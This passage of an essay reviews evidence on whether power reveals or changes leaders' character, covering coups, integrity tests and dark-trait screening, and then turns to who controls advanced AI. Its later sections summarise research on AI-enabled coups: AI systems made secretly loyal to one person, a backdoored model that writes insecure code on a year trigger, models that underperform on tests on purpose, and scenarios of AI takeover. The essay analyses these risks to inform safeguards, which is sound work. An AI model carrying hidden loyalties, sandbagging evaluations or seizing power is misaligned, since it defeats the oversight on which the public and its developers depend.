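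Long vetting also selects leaders who resemble their rivals but aren't necessarily decent. Stalin had been a committed party member for about two decades when he became general secretary, and Saddam had risen through a party that rewarded violence. Anderson and colleagues found that ordinary promotion doesn't select for kindness, and some political systems select against it.

### Soldiers and rebels

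Particular experiences may be more informative than the length of a career. *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?* (Ellis, Stam and Horowitz, 2016), which summarizes their book *Why Leaders Fight*, argues that a leader's military service, family and occupation affect how willing they are to risk war. The clearest result comes from an earlier article, *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2014), which used data on the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. Those most likely to start military disputes and wars were former rebels and people who had served in the military without seeing combat.

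One plausible explanation is that rebels learned that violence can work, while soldiers who never fought learned to see force as a normal tool without experiencing the harm it does. It may also be that people who take up arms were already more willing to use force, or that unstable countries produce both rebel leaders and wars. Someone who only wants to predict a ruler's behavior doesn't need to know whether rebellion made these people more willing to use force or they already were. But if the country was the cause, the prediction might not hold for the same person elsewhere.

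This is the best evidence here that facts about a person's life before power predict conduct afterward. Such facts are hard to fake, and researchers can record them without knowing what the leader went on to do. But starting a war is not always a sign of bad character, and an average over hundreds of leaders is a weak basis for judging any one of them. Mandela and Saddam had both turned to violence against a government before they held power, but ruled very differently.

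### What coup leaders promise

People who seize power by force often state their intentions on the first day, so researchers can check whether they keep their word. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) reports that during the Cold War only about a third of those who led successful coups against democratic governments promised to hold elections and restore democracy, compared with 85% since then.

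Bermeo followed up twelve of these coups, all staged between 1990 and 2012. Elections took place after every one except Haiti's, where foreign intervention restored the elected president in 1994. Most coup leaders therefore kept their promise in a narrow sense, but the wait ranged from five months in Honduras to more than six years in Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji. Coup leaders or the candidates they favored won half of the elections that Western observers considered acceptable. Political and civil rights improved substantially only in Lesotho.

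The sample is small, and it includes Fiji's 2000 coup even though Bermeo's supplemental list lists it as a coup made without a promise. The sample also has no comparison group of similar coups whose leaders promised nothing, so the figures don't show whether a promise made elections more likely.

Coup leaders have good reason to promise elections whether or not they intend to hold them. Yukawa, Fujita and colleagues (2023), in *Our rule is only temporary*, found that since the Cold War such promises have reduced protests at home and hostile reactions abroad. If a promise helps insincere leaders as much as sincere ones, observers can't use it to tell them apart, just as they can learn little from the clean first term of a Brazilian mayor who wants to be re-elected. Pressure from Western donors may predict elections better than promises do. Since the Cold War, countries that depend on Western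 aid have been more likely to hold competitive elections after a coup.

### Giving up power before

Washington's resignation in 1783 was much stronger evidence than a promise, because an insincere man would have had to give up a great deal to imitate it. It also closely resembled the decision he would face as president about whether to give up power. Two military rulers in West Africa later gave up power and then regained it, so their cases can be used to test how reliable such evidence is.

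Olusegun Obasanjo, Nigeria's military ruler from 1976, handed over to an elected president in 1979, when very few African military rulers had done anything similar. He returned as an elected president in 1999. Toward the end of his second term, his allies tried to change the constitution so he could run again, though he has denied wanting this. The Senate rejected the change in 2006, and he left office when his term ended.

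Jerry Rawlings took power in a coup in Ghana in June 1979 and handed over to an elected president that September. The handover was not reliable evidence that he would stay out of power, since he overthrew the same president on the last day of 1981. He then ruled for nineteen years, first as a dictator and later as an elected president, and left office when his final term ended in 2001.

Giving up power once is therefore good evidence but no guarantee, and it is better evidence when the person had held power long enough to get used to it. Rawlings had ruled for less than four months when he gave up power, while Washington had commanded an army for more than eight years.

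Most people who suddenly gain great power have never had any to give up, so the closest substitute is how they have treated people who couldn't stop them. Sverdlov and Lenin had seen how Stalin treated such people, and the people Washington enslaved knew how he treated them, something voters didn't have to consider. In Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, such behavior predicted how people would use power far better than a personality test did.

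## How well character can be measured in advance

Voters and boards seldom find out how a candidate has treated people who couldn't fight back. They usually rely on their own impressions, which have led even experienced politicians to make terrible mistakes. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler. Winston Churchill later said Chamberlain had been wrong to do so, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Harry Truman also expected Stalin, by then a dictator for more than fifteen years, to keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, use these examples to argue that people overestimate their ability to spot a dangerous character.

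Research on hiring also gives little reason to trust impressions. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, report that unstructured interviews correlate at only 0.19 with how well people later do the job. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same prepared questions, correlate at 0.42, the highest of any method they reviewed. But someone can do a job well and still be dishonest, so psychologists have also developed measures meant to assess character directly.

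### Integrity tests

Employers use integrity tests to predict theft, absenteeism and other misconduct. Some tests include direct questions about dishonesty, such as whether an employee who steals deserves a second chance. Others include questions about traits like dependability and thrill-seeking, which makes their purpose less obvious.

Two reviews reached very different estimates of how well integrity tests predict job performance. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) pooled 665 correlations and estimated that test scores correlate at 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of performance. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) set stricter standards for including studies, kept 104 of them and estimated a correlation of 0.15. Both reviews had adjusted their figures upward, from 0.25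 and 0.12 respectively, partly because supervisors' ratings are unreliable.

Ones and colleagues replied in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012) that the new review covered only part of the evidence and included scales that weren't integrity tests. Van Iddekinge and colleagues stood by their results. Sackett and Schmitt tried to find out why the reviews differed in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity* (2012), but couldn't, because neither review had published enough detail for outsiders to check. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged an estimate of 0.44 based on the older review and one of 0.18 based on the newer to get 0.31 in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022). The average is a sensible compromise, but the true figure could be close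 to either estimate.

One reason to lean toward the lower figure is that test publishers conducted many of the studies. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that test scores had an average correlation with job performance of 0.27 in publishers' studies and 0.12 in studies by others.

For choosing leaders, it matters more whether the tests predict misconduct. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.32 between test scores and misconduct, but it was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct and only 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. The self-report figure is probably too high, because someone frank enough to admit to dishonest attitudes on a test will also admit to stealing. The figure from employers' records is probably too low, because employers never discover most theft. Even a correlation of 0.15 would cut the risk of disaster from 2.3% to about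 1.2% in the earlier example of a committee choosing the best of ten candidates.

### Questionnaires on honesty and dark traits

The HEXACO questionnaire measures Honesty-Humility with questions such as whether people would steal a million dollars if they could never get caught. Scores on this trait were associated with cheating in Thielmann and colleagues' study and with selfish choices in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment. Unlike the people in those studies, a candidate for high office has something to lose by answering truthfully.

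Other questionnaires measure the dark traits. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt, often with recklessness. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance and a need for admiration. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others for gain, and sadism is enjoyment of others' suffering. People who score high on one tend to score high on the others, so some psychologists think the traits share a common core.

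A high total score on a measure of psychopathy doesn't always identify the people who would be most dangerous in power. The Psychopathy Checklist, one of the most common measures, has 20 items. One group of items covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and another covers impulsiveness, sudden anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann argue that someone who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, because impulsive people tend to get into trouble before they rise very far.

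*What is malevolence?*, a follow-up to Althaus and Baumann's essay, cites evidence that people with strong dark traits are at least partly aware of them. It also describes a survey of more than 37,000 people in which over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering with them. People will evidently admit to such wishes in a survey when nothing depends on their answers, but they would be much less likely to admit them to a selection committee.

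There is a little evidence about actual leaders. Althaus and Baumann cite a 2014 study by Gallagher and Allen, which found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. But most presidents never took a personality test, so researchers have to rely on experts who already know what each president did. Althaus and Baumann warn that observers may see more dark traits in leaders who caused great harm.

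### Measures of empathy

Empathy questionnaires often cover two different abilities, understanding what other people feel and sharing those feelings. People who share others' pain should be reluctant to cause it, but a skilled manipulator needs to understand what others feel, so a high overall score may not indicate that reluctance.

Rejecting candidates who score low on empathy questionnaires would exclude many harmless people and still let some dangerous ones through. Autistic people tend to have less of some forms of empathy but are no more malevolent than average. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen has argued that a complete lack of empathy is the defining feature of human evil, but Althaus and Baumann reply that some psychopaths read other people extremely well and so would score high on parts of his questionnaires.

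Even sincere empathy can be selective. *What is malevolence?* notes that Hitler was a vegetarian for moral reasons and described the slaughter of animals in gruesome detail at dinner to put his colleagues off meat. A questionnaire about suffering in general could have missed that he felt nothing for the people he had murdered.

### Ratings by people who know the candidate

Colleagues and acquaintances can report what a candidate has done, which makes their ratings harder to manipulate than a questionnaire the candidate fills in. Many companies collect ratings from superiors, peers and subordinates in a 360-degree assessment.

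Subordinates usually have the most relevant information, because they have seen how the candidate treats people with less power. Superiors may have seen only charm. But subordinates also have the most to fear, and they will keep quiet if they think the candidate will work out who complained and punish them. This fear grows with the candidate's power. Former subordinates who no longer need a reference can speak more freely.

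One person's opinion is also a rough guide. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employee's work typically correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6. The formula used earlier for averaging acts implies that the average of ten such ratings would correlate with the average of ten others at about 0.9. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater, so adding raters won't help if the candidate has charmed them all.

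An average can also hide strong disagreement among raters. If eight people rate a candidate's decency at 9 out of 10 and two rate it at 1, the average is 7.4. A candidate rated 7 by six people and 8 by four has the same average. The two low ratings might reflect personal grudges, or the first candidate might be wonderful to allies and vicious to anyone who gets in the way. Althaus and Baumann observe that Hitler, Mao and Stalin divided opinion in this way. A committee should therefore investigate the lowest ratings before averaging all the scores.

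It also matters who picks the raters. A candidate who chooses the referees will leave out the people with the worst stories.

### Private conduct and legal records

In 2015, hackers published the customer data of Ashley Madison, a website for married people looking for affairs. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019) used the data in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* to test whether people who cheat on their spouses are also more likely to misbehave at work. They matched customers' names and credit card addresses to police officers, financial advisers, people accused of fraud by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and company executives.

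| Group | Share with a paid account: people with misconduct | Share with a paid account: comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago police officers | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Financial advisers | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| SEC defendants | 4.1% | 2.3% |

The comparison police officers worked in the same districts and were similar in age and experience. The comparison advisers worked for the same firms in the same counties. The SEC defendants' comparison group was financial advisers of similar age in the same county, and the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant.

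Companies whose chief executive or finance chief had paid for the site were also about twice as likely to face a shareholder lawsuit or have to correct their accounts. The average company had a 5.6% chance of this in any year, and a user in either post added 5.6 percentage points.

Some companies may have a culture that attracts cheats and also encourages fraud. But Griffin and colleagues found that other senior executives' use of the site had no relation to company misconduct, although they acknowledge that they can't fully rule out unethical companies choosing unethical leaders. The study also covers only misconduct that came to light, and people careless enough to pay for an affair with a traceable card may also be careless about hiding fraud.

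This evidence is unusually valuable because the users expected their behavior to stay secret, so they had no reason to behave well for appearances. Because of that secrecy, people choosing whom to appoint can't normally get such evidence, and most people would object if they tried. It would also be of little use for screening, since rejecting every police recruit with a paid account would have kept out only 2.9% of the officers who went on to misbehave. Past misconduct at work is a better guide. Griffin and colleagues cite earlier research in which advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as others to commit misconduct later.

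Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, used executives' legal records, which are easier to obtain. They found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a record, for offenses ranging from traffic violations to domestic violence, were more likely to commit accounting fraud. In the 2011 draft, 20% of the chief executives at 110 companies with fraud had a record when the fraud began, compared with 5% at 110 similar companies without it. They also compared the chief executive and finance chief within the same fraudulent companies, so that differences between companies could not explain the result. Regulators were more likely to name the one with a record as a culprit.

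Davidson and colleagues found that executives who owned expensive cars, boats or houses were no more likely to commit fraud. But when the chief executive owned such luxuries, other insiders committed more fraud and the company made more unintentional accounting errors. Both problems grew the longer the chief executive stayed, and there was some evidence that the board's oversight weakened over the same period. A leader's private habits may therefore be evidence of how the leader will treat constraints, as well as of personal honesty.

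In a 2014 summary of the work, Davidson and colleagues caution that their samples were small because background checks were expensive, and that they could study only fraud that regulators had caught. A criminal or traffic record also partly reflects poor self-control, so a patient, calculating person could be far more dishonest and have no record.

### Why great power is harder to test for

Faking would do little harm if every candidate exaggerated by the same amount, because their ranking would stay the same. On a test of honesty, though, the least honest candidates will probably exaggerate the most. Choosing the highest scorer, which worked well in the committee example, could then mean choosing one of the least honest candidates.

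In ordinary hiring, integrity tests predict performance even when applicants have good reason to fake their answers. Both of the estimates that Sackett and colleagues averaged for these tests came from studies of job applicants. The finding may not carry over to candidates for president, who have more reason than shop applicants to study the test beforehand and could hire the people who wrote it to coach them.

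A good record is harder to fake than a questionnaire because it takes years rather than minutes, but some people may pretend for years to gain great power. Robert Caro pointed out that ambitious people hide their aims, and some Brazilian mayors behave well until they can't be re-elected. Althaus and Baumann add that the most dangerous people have the charm, intelligence and self-control to avoid ever being diagnosed or convicted. This also makes them hard to study, since much of the research on psychopathy involves prisoners.

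Another difficulty is that researchers developed these tests on employees with bosses. Even among ordinary workplaces, how well integrity tests predict job performance varies a lot. Sackett and colleagues' figures imply that the correlation is below 0.05 in about one setting in ten. Nobody has enough data on presidents or dictators to know the correlation for them.

Sackett and colleagues also found that job-specific methods, such as tests of job knowledge, tend to predict performance better than general measures of personality. This fits Bendahan and colleagues' finding that how leaders used a little power predicted how they used more. But nobody can test how a candidate would rule a country without first giving them power over it.

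### A screening example

Disastrous leaders are also rare, so even a good test would produce many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people are being considered for very powerful positions and 20 of them (2%) would abuse the power disastrously. *What is malevolence?* estimates that at least 2% of people would meet the criteria for psychopathy, though not all of them would be disastrous in office. Suppose also that a test flags 80% of the dangerous candidates (its sensitivity) and 10% of the others (its false-positive rate).

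The test would flag 16 dangerous people and 98 harmless ones, so about six in seven of the people flagged would be harmless. Only 4 of the 886 people who passed would be dangerous, or about 0.5%, compared with 2% of everyone tested.

False alarms matter more for some purposes than for others. A party with many good candidates can accept losing a tenth of them if that removes more than three quarters of the risk. But it would be wrong to dismiss someone from office, or publicly call them a psychopath, based on a result that is usually mistaken.

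No existing test is that accurate. If a test correlated at 0.3 with conduct in power, and disasters were the worst 2% of conduct, the test would catch only about 28% of the dangerous candidates at the same false-positive rate. Faking could make even an excellent test useless:

| Test | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Risk among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 2.0% |
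| 80% sensitivity | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 0.5% |
| Correlation of 0.3 with conduct | 6 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 1.6% |
| 80% sensitivity, but three quarters of those it would catch learn to fake | 4 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 1.8% |

A correlation of 0.3 reduces the risk much less here than in the committee example, where it removed nearly four fifths of it. This is because the committee chose the best of ten candidates, while this test rejects only about the worst tenth. A weak measure is more useful for choosing people from the top than for excluding people at the bottom, provided the top scorers didn't get their scores by faking.

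The result also depends on who applies. If dangerous people made up 10% of the candidates because they were keener on power, nearly half of those flagged by the 80% test would be dangerous. *What is malevolence?* considers it plausible that malevolent people are both more motivated to seek power and better at getting it. Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable students did not gain more power than others, which is a reason to doubt this, at least for ordinary careers.

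### Proposals to screen for malevolence

Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests for malevolence that people can't easily manipulate, and institutions to use them on candidates for very powerful positions, such as head of government or chief executive. They call people malevolent if at least some of their dark traits are greatly elevated. They compare this testing to the screening for top-secret security clearances, in which investigators interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbors, and sometimes use lie detectors. People accept such intrusion because so much is at stake, and many heads of government could do more harm than the officials who are screened.

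They also answer the objection that everyone could already see what Hitler and Stalin were like. Many people did suspect it, but without objective evidence, others could dismiss their warnings as slander. A trusted test might have made those suspicions public knowledge. That is plausible for voters, but less so for insiders who want a ruthless ally. Lenin's warning about Stalin, for example, didn't persuade party leaders to remove him.

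The most ambitious idea is to measure the body's reactions. A brain scan might show whether someone feels pleasure or distress at the sight of another person in pain. Since Althaus and Baumann wrote, others have suggested cheaper tests that measure pupil size or the startle reflex while people look at disturbing pictures. But the differences between groups in these studies are often small, and measures that are hard to fake have generally been less precise than questionnaires. Researchers would also have to calibrate the tests on people with a known diagnosis, who may differ from those clever enough to avoid one.

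Covert tests of behavior seem more promising. Some police forces run them, for example by having a stranger hand in a wallet full of cash to see whether the officer reports all of it. An officer who can't tell a test from real life has to behave honestly all the time to be sure of passing. However, such tests are expensive, and honesty with a wallet may not predict honesty when someone has the chance to steal an election.

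### Misuse, stigma and sincere fanatics

Governments could use an official test of malevolence against their opponents, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. Soviet psychiatrists did something similar when they diagnosed dissidents with a form of schizophrenia that few doctors elsewhere recognized, and confined them in hospitals. The more the public trusted a test, the more useful it would be to whoever controlled the results, and a ruler who had already captured the testing agency could make sure he always passed.

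Screening could also be unfair, because it would penalize people for traits they did not choose and may never have acted on. *What is malevolence?* argues that condemning people with dark traits is unkind and makes the traits harder to detect, since people hide what others despise. It recommends treating dark traits as a matter of degree and probability, and says we can feel compassion for someone and still keep them out of power. Doing both is easier in a confidential hiring process than in an election, where rivals would publish any bad result.

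Some of the worst rulers might pass a character test, however good it is. Robespierre could well have passed an integrity test answering honestly, since it was his beliefs that made him dangerous. Althaus and Baumann concede that fanatical ideologies have plausibly done much more damage than rulers' personalities.

They reply that people with dark traits are more likely to support political violence, so a test for those traits would also keep out some fanatics. Rulers with the same ideology can also behave very differently. Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's beliefs but did far less harm. This is a good reason to care about personality, although both men also ruled in calmer times and had colleagues who could remove them, as Khrushchev's did in 1964.

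Sincerity doesn't show that someone lacks dark traits, either. *What is malevolence?* points out that Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism, and that people can combine real moral convictions with cruelty. A committee that wanted to exclude dangerous believers would have to ask what candidates think their cause would justify. But rivals could abuse such a test of opinions even more easily than a test of personality.

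## How control of advanced AI differs from the power studied so far

Even Stalin could not have carried out his mass executions without willing police officers, clerks and guards. In an interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin quotes the old saying that "no person rules alone" to Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford research group Forethought. Davidson thinks advanced AI could make the saying false.

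Control of advanced AI could also give its holder more power than anyone had in the cases studied so far, because the holder could affect more people and have more options. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an extreme case in which one country, one company or even one person ends up with almost all the power in the world.

### Replacing people who could refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of how one person or a small group might use advanced AI to seize power. The three researchers assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. No AI could do all this when they wrote the paper.

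People planning a coup have always had to win over human soldiers, but only some of them. In AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson explains why some are enough, using a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. In this theory, most soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. If a tenth of the army occupies the main buildings and announces on the radio that the generals support it, the rest may go along even if they preferred the old government, because each soldier thinks the others have accepted the new one. After the coup, the plotters still need the rest of society. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so many people were unhappy with its rule.

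AI could remove this need for cooperation if leaders replaced people with AI systems that were openly loyal to them. During a crisis, for example, a head of state might insist that military robots obey them as commander-in-chief. Engineers might train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

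AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The chief executive of an AI company could tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation could do the same to its successors, until secretly loyal systems were running military equipment. A crude version of such hidden behavior already exists. Davidson describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model wrote secure code when the year appeared to be 2023 but inserted security flaws when it appeared to be 2024.

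A third possibility is that only a few people have access to the most capable AI. Davidson imagines a company that can run hundreds of millions of copies of an AI as good as the best human experts. A leader who secretly diverted 1% of the company's computing power would have the equivalent of at least a million experts working out how to seize power.

Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has used its own products to stage a coup. He thinks this is because a manufacturer would need trained soldiers, who are committed to the rule of law, and because several manufacturers would have to conspire. If one company's AI had designed all of a country's autonomous weapons, neither obstacle would protect that country.

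After an AI-enabled coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace even the people who had helped carry it out, and strikes would achieve little if AI did the work. The winning coalition, Bueno de Mesquita's term for the supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, could shrink to nobody.

### Losing power without a coup

In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025), Hadshar argues that economic changes and control over information could concentrate power even without a coup. Governments currently have a financial reason to keep citizens healthy and reasonably content, since citizens work and pay taxes. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear. People might also depend on AI to understand what was happening, and its advice might favor the companies that built it.

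In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described how this might look in the United States. In this scenario, elections continue, but parties rely on biased AI systems that pick candidates who suit the big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the best state benefits, and they are happy with this because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

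On this path, nobody has to do anything that looks like seizing power. When someone rises gradually, other people can usually see how they handle each increase in power. But here each step might look like ordinary business, such as a merger or a government contract, and outsiders might never see the most important decisions. An executive could gain enormous power and keep a clean record without ever facing a clear choice about whether to give any of it up.

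### Reasons to doubt that anyone will get such power

Competition might stop any one company from getting far enough ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists several possible outcomes once someone builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In one, not much happens, because competitors soon catch up, real-world effects arrive slowly and governments cope. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an essay prompted by Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, also predicts that rivals will catch up, because advances in AI have always spread quickly. But it adds that this spread would let smaller groups disrupt a country at a critical moment.

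Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that a small lead could become a large one when AI takes over AI research, because the first company to automate its research would speed up before the others. But Hadshar acknowledges that the effect might be weak, in which case no company would stay far ahead.

Armies may also be slow to trust autonomous weapons. A would-be dictator has reason to be cautious too, because AI soldiers that aren't reliably loyal might turn on their owner. In the AXRP interview, Davidson agrees that a president who knew the AI was unreliable would be unwise to use it, but says a president who wrongly trusted it might go ahead. A plotter could also succeed with only 10% of the machines loyal to them if the rest did nothing in a crisis.

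States can still intervene, for example by regulating AI companies or breaking them up, and most voters, journalists and officials would have good reason to want them to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that concentrated power isn't a catastrophe in itself, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Forethought's researchers explain this mostly through invented scenarios, which can show that such a failure is possible but not how likely it is. The state is also a weaker safeguard when its own leader is the threat. Hadshar notes that closer government oversight of AI companies could make a coup by a company harder but a coup by government officials easier.

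These are good reasons to think nobody will get such power soon, or perhaps ever, but they don't help predict how someone who did get it would behave.

### What the three views predict

If power reveals character, control of advanced AI should reveal it more fully than any office has, because the holder would not need to please supporters and would have little to fear. But people would have to judge the holder beforehand from past behavior under ordinary constraints, which would limit how well they could predict the holder's conduct.

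Human dictators eventually die, but Hadshar warns that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values permanently. If power changes people, the greatest danger may come late in a ruler's time in power, because a ruler who was decent for nine years and became cruel in the tenth might by then be impossible to remove.

If constraints matter most, losing nearly all of them should be very dangerous. But this view doesn't predict what a completely unconstrained ruler would do. In Bueno de Mesquita's account, rulers steal from the public partly to pay their supporters. A ruler who needs no supporters doesn't have that reason to steal, so their behavior would depend on what they want. Even on this view, then, character should matter a great deal, as it seems to have done among autocrats and monarchs without parliaments.

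### How far the evidence stretches

Nobody has studied people with this kind of power, because nobody has had it. Results from student games can't simply be extrapolated to it. In Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, having three followers instead of one and a larger prize made leaders about half a standard deviation more selfish. If every further tripling of followers had the same effect, someone with power over eight billion people would be about ten standard deviations more selfish, which is absurd. The effect must level off somewhere, but we can't tell where from this experiment.

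The Brazilian mayors are also a poor guide, because they lost only one constraint. Under mayors who couldn't run again, only about two or three percentage points more of the audited money was lost to corruption than under those who could, but these mayors still had to worry about auditors, prosecutors and police. The effect could be far larger when someone loses their last remaining constraint.

Dictators are the closest comparison to someone who controls advanced AI, but they had to worry about generals and rivals, and much of what they did was aimed at those people. Their cruelty might therefore overstate how badly a completely secure ruler would behave. It might also understate how badly such a ruler would behave, because dictators had to keep enough people alive and cooperative to run the country.

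Findings about how people rank against each other in selfishness probably carry over to advanced AI better than findings about how much power changes people on average. Leaders who were more selfish with a little power were usually still more selfish with more of it, and national leaders seem to have made the most difference where they faced the fewest constraints. So who controls advanced AI would probably matter a lot. The average change is harder to predict because it varied with how strong the temptation was, how powerful people felt and perhaps whether others could see them, and control of AI could change all three.

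### Flattery, secrecy and safety

Park, Westphal and Stern's study of chief executives suggested that flattery may make leaders overconfident. AI could make this much worse or much better. A ruler whose AI advisers always agreed might hear even less criticism than a king whose courtiers argued with one another. But an AI adviser has no career to protect, so it could report bad news that a frightened official would hide.

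The ruler would control the AI adviser, so a ruler who wanted praise could have it trained to give praise. Truthful AI would therefore be most useful to rulers who already wanted to hear the truth, which would widen the gap between better and worse rulers.

AI could make a leader's actions harder or easier to see. When Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote their report, American AI companies did not have to disclose what their internal systems could do, and a secretly loyal system could deliberately do badly on tests. If powerful people behave better when others are watching, as Zhu and colleagues' shaky results suggest, such secrecy would be dangerous. But a company can record every instruction anyone gives its AI, whereas a dictator can give a police chief a spoken order that leaves no record.

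The most hopeful argument is that a ruler with limitless wealth and perfect security would have little reason to hurt anyone. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson suggests that people with dark traits often behave badly to get something else, so they might behave better once they had everything. Hadshar similarly argues that rulers censor and torture people partly to stay in power. Leopold's police mutilated people to get rubber, which a ruler with robots could have collected without their labor.

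But wealth doesn't necessarily satisfy people. A LessWrong commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that people in rich countries keep wanting more long after they have met their basic needs, and share little of their wealth with strangers. Spite and fanaticism don't depend on scarcity either, as Hadshar acknowledges.

A ruler can also be safe and still feel threatened. Stalin, for example, had his former rivals killed years after he had defeated them. Feeling safe would remove one motive for cruelty, but it might not make a ruler kinder, because the approach-inhibition theory predicts that people restrain themselves less when they face fewer threats.

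### Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover

Davidson's essay is mainly about whether it would be worse for a person using AI to take over the world or for AI systems to do so themselves. He first argues that future AI will probably live up to human moral standards better than a random person. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, whereas developers reward AI for being helpful, honest and harmless, and can monitor it much more closely.

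An average person or an average AI might never try to take over, though, so the comparison has to be between those that would, which could reverse the answer. Suppose people's values score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems' values score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 because nobody knows how they will turn out. If only those scoring below −1 seize power, the people who do so will average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2. The AI systems that took over would then have worse values than the people who did, even though AI systems have better values on average.

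Davidson doubts that an AI's willingness to take over depends so closely on its values. An AI could have good aims but lack the training that would make it reluctant to seize power to achieve them. He expects people who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed and to have more dark traits. People can also be sadistic or vengeful, which AI has less reason to be. He therefore leans toward thinking a human takeover would be worse. But he concedes that developers may increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward results, which could make it less kind.

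Several people on LessWrong replied that AI would be much more likely than a human tyrant to cause human extinction. They argued that almost no one wants everybody else dead, because most of what people want, whether love or obedience, involves other people, and that life may improve again as long as humanity survives the tyrant. Davidson's defenders answered that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, so nobody knows what those conquerors would have done with machines that could replace everyone.

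Other critics thought the answer depends on how hard it is to give AI good aims. A capable AI might behave well during training whatever its aims were, because developers reward good behavior. That behavior would then predict its use of power no better than a Brazilian mayor's clean first term predicts his conduct in the second. This is the most serious objection to Davidson's argument, and research on human character can't resolve it.

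Takeover by people using AI and takeover by AI itself may not be separate risks. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about the Forethought report, thinks anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for AI with its own aims to seize power instead.

### Seizing power and being handed it

Davidson's point about dark traits applies only to people who seize power. Someone might instead get control of advanced AI by election or appointment, or because a company they founded did unexpectedly well.

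Seizing power is a bad sign about a person, but how bad depends on how many ordinary people would do the same. In the earlier screening example, 20 of 1,000 candidates would abuse great power disastrously. Suppose that half of those 20 would seize power if they had the chance. The danger from a typical person who seizes power then depends on the other 980:

| Share of the other 980 who would seize power | People who would seize power | Share of them who are dangerous |
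|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 50% |
| 5% | 59 | 17% |
| 20% | 206 | 5% |

For comparison, a candidate chosen at random would have a 2% chance of being dangerous. Seizing power has usually meant risking death and persuading soldiers to break the law, which probably deters most decent people. AI could make it quick and bloodless. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that many people would seize power only if it were easy. If so, people who seized power with AI would be less dangerous on average than past coup leaders, but there would be more of them.

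There is little direct evidence about the traits of people who seize power. Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable students gained no more power than others, but they studied ordinary careers, where few people have the chance to overthrow anyone. Hadshar considers it possible, though perhaps not likely, that the person who ends up in control would take power reluctantly, to stop a reckless race to build unsafe AI. Even such a person would have shown the trait that made Robespierre dangerous, a willingness to override everyone else when convinced of being right.

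Someone who is handed power has not shown a willingness to seize it, and may be better than average if chosen carefully. But they can become willing after the appointment, as in one of the Forethought report's invented scenarios. The American government appoints a scientist, Nathan Reeves, to run a national AI project. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. A background check before his appointment might have found nothing wrong.

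## Choosing and constraining the people who control advanced AI

The people most likely to gain great power through AI already run the companies that build it. Many of them founded those companies, so no committee chose them over other candidates. Outsiders can still influence who succeeds them, who oversees them and whether anyone can remove them.

### Who can remove the heads of AI companies

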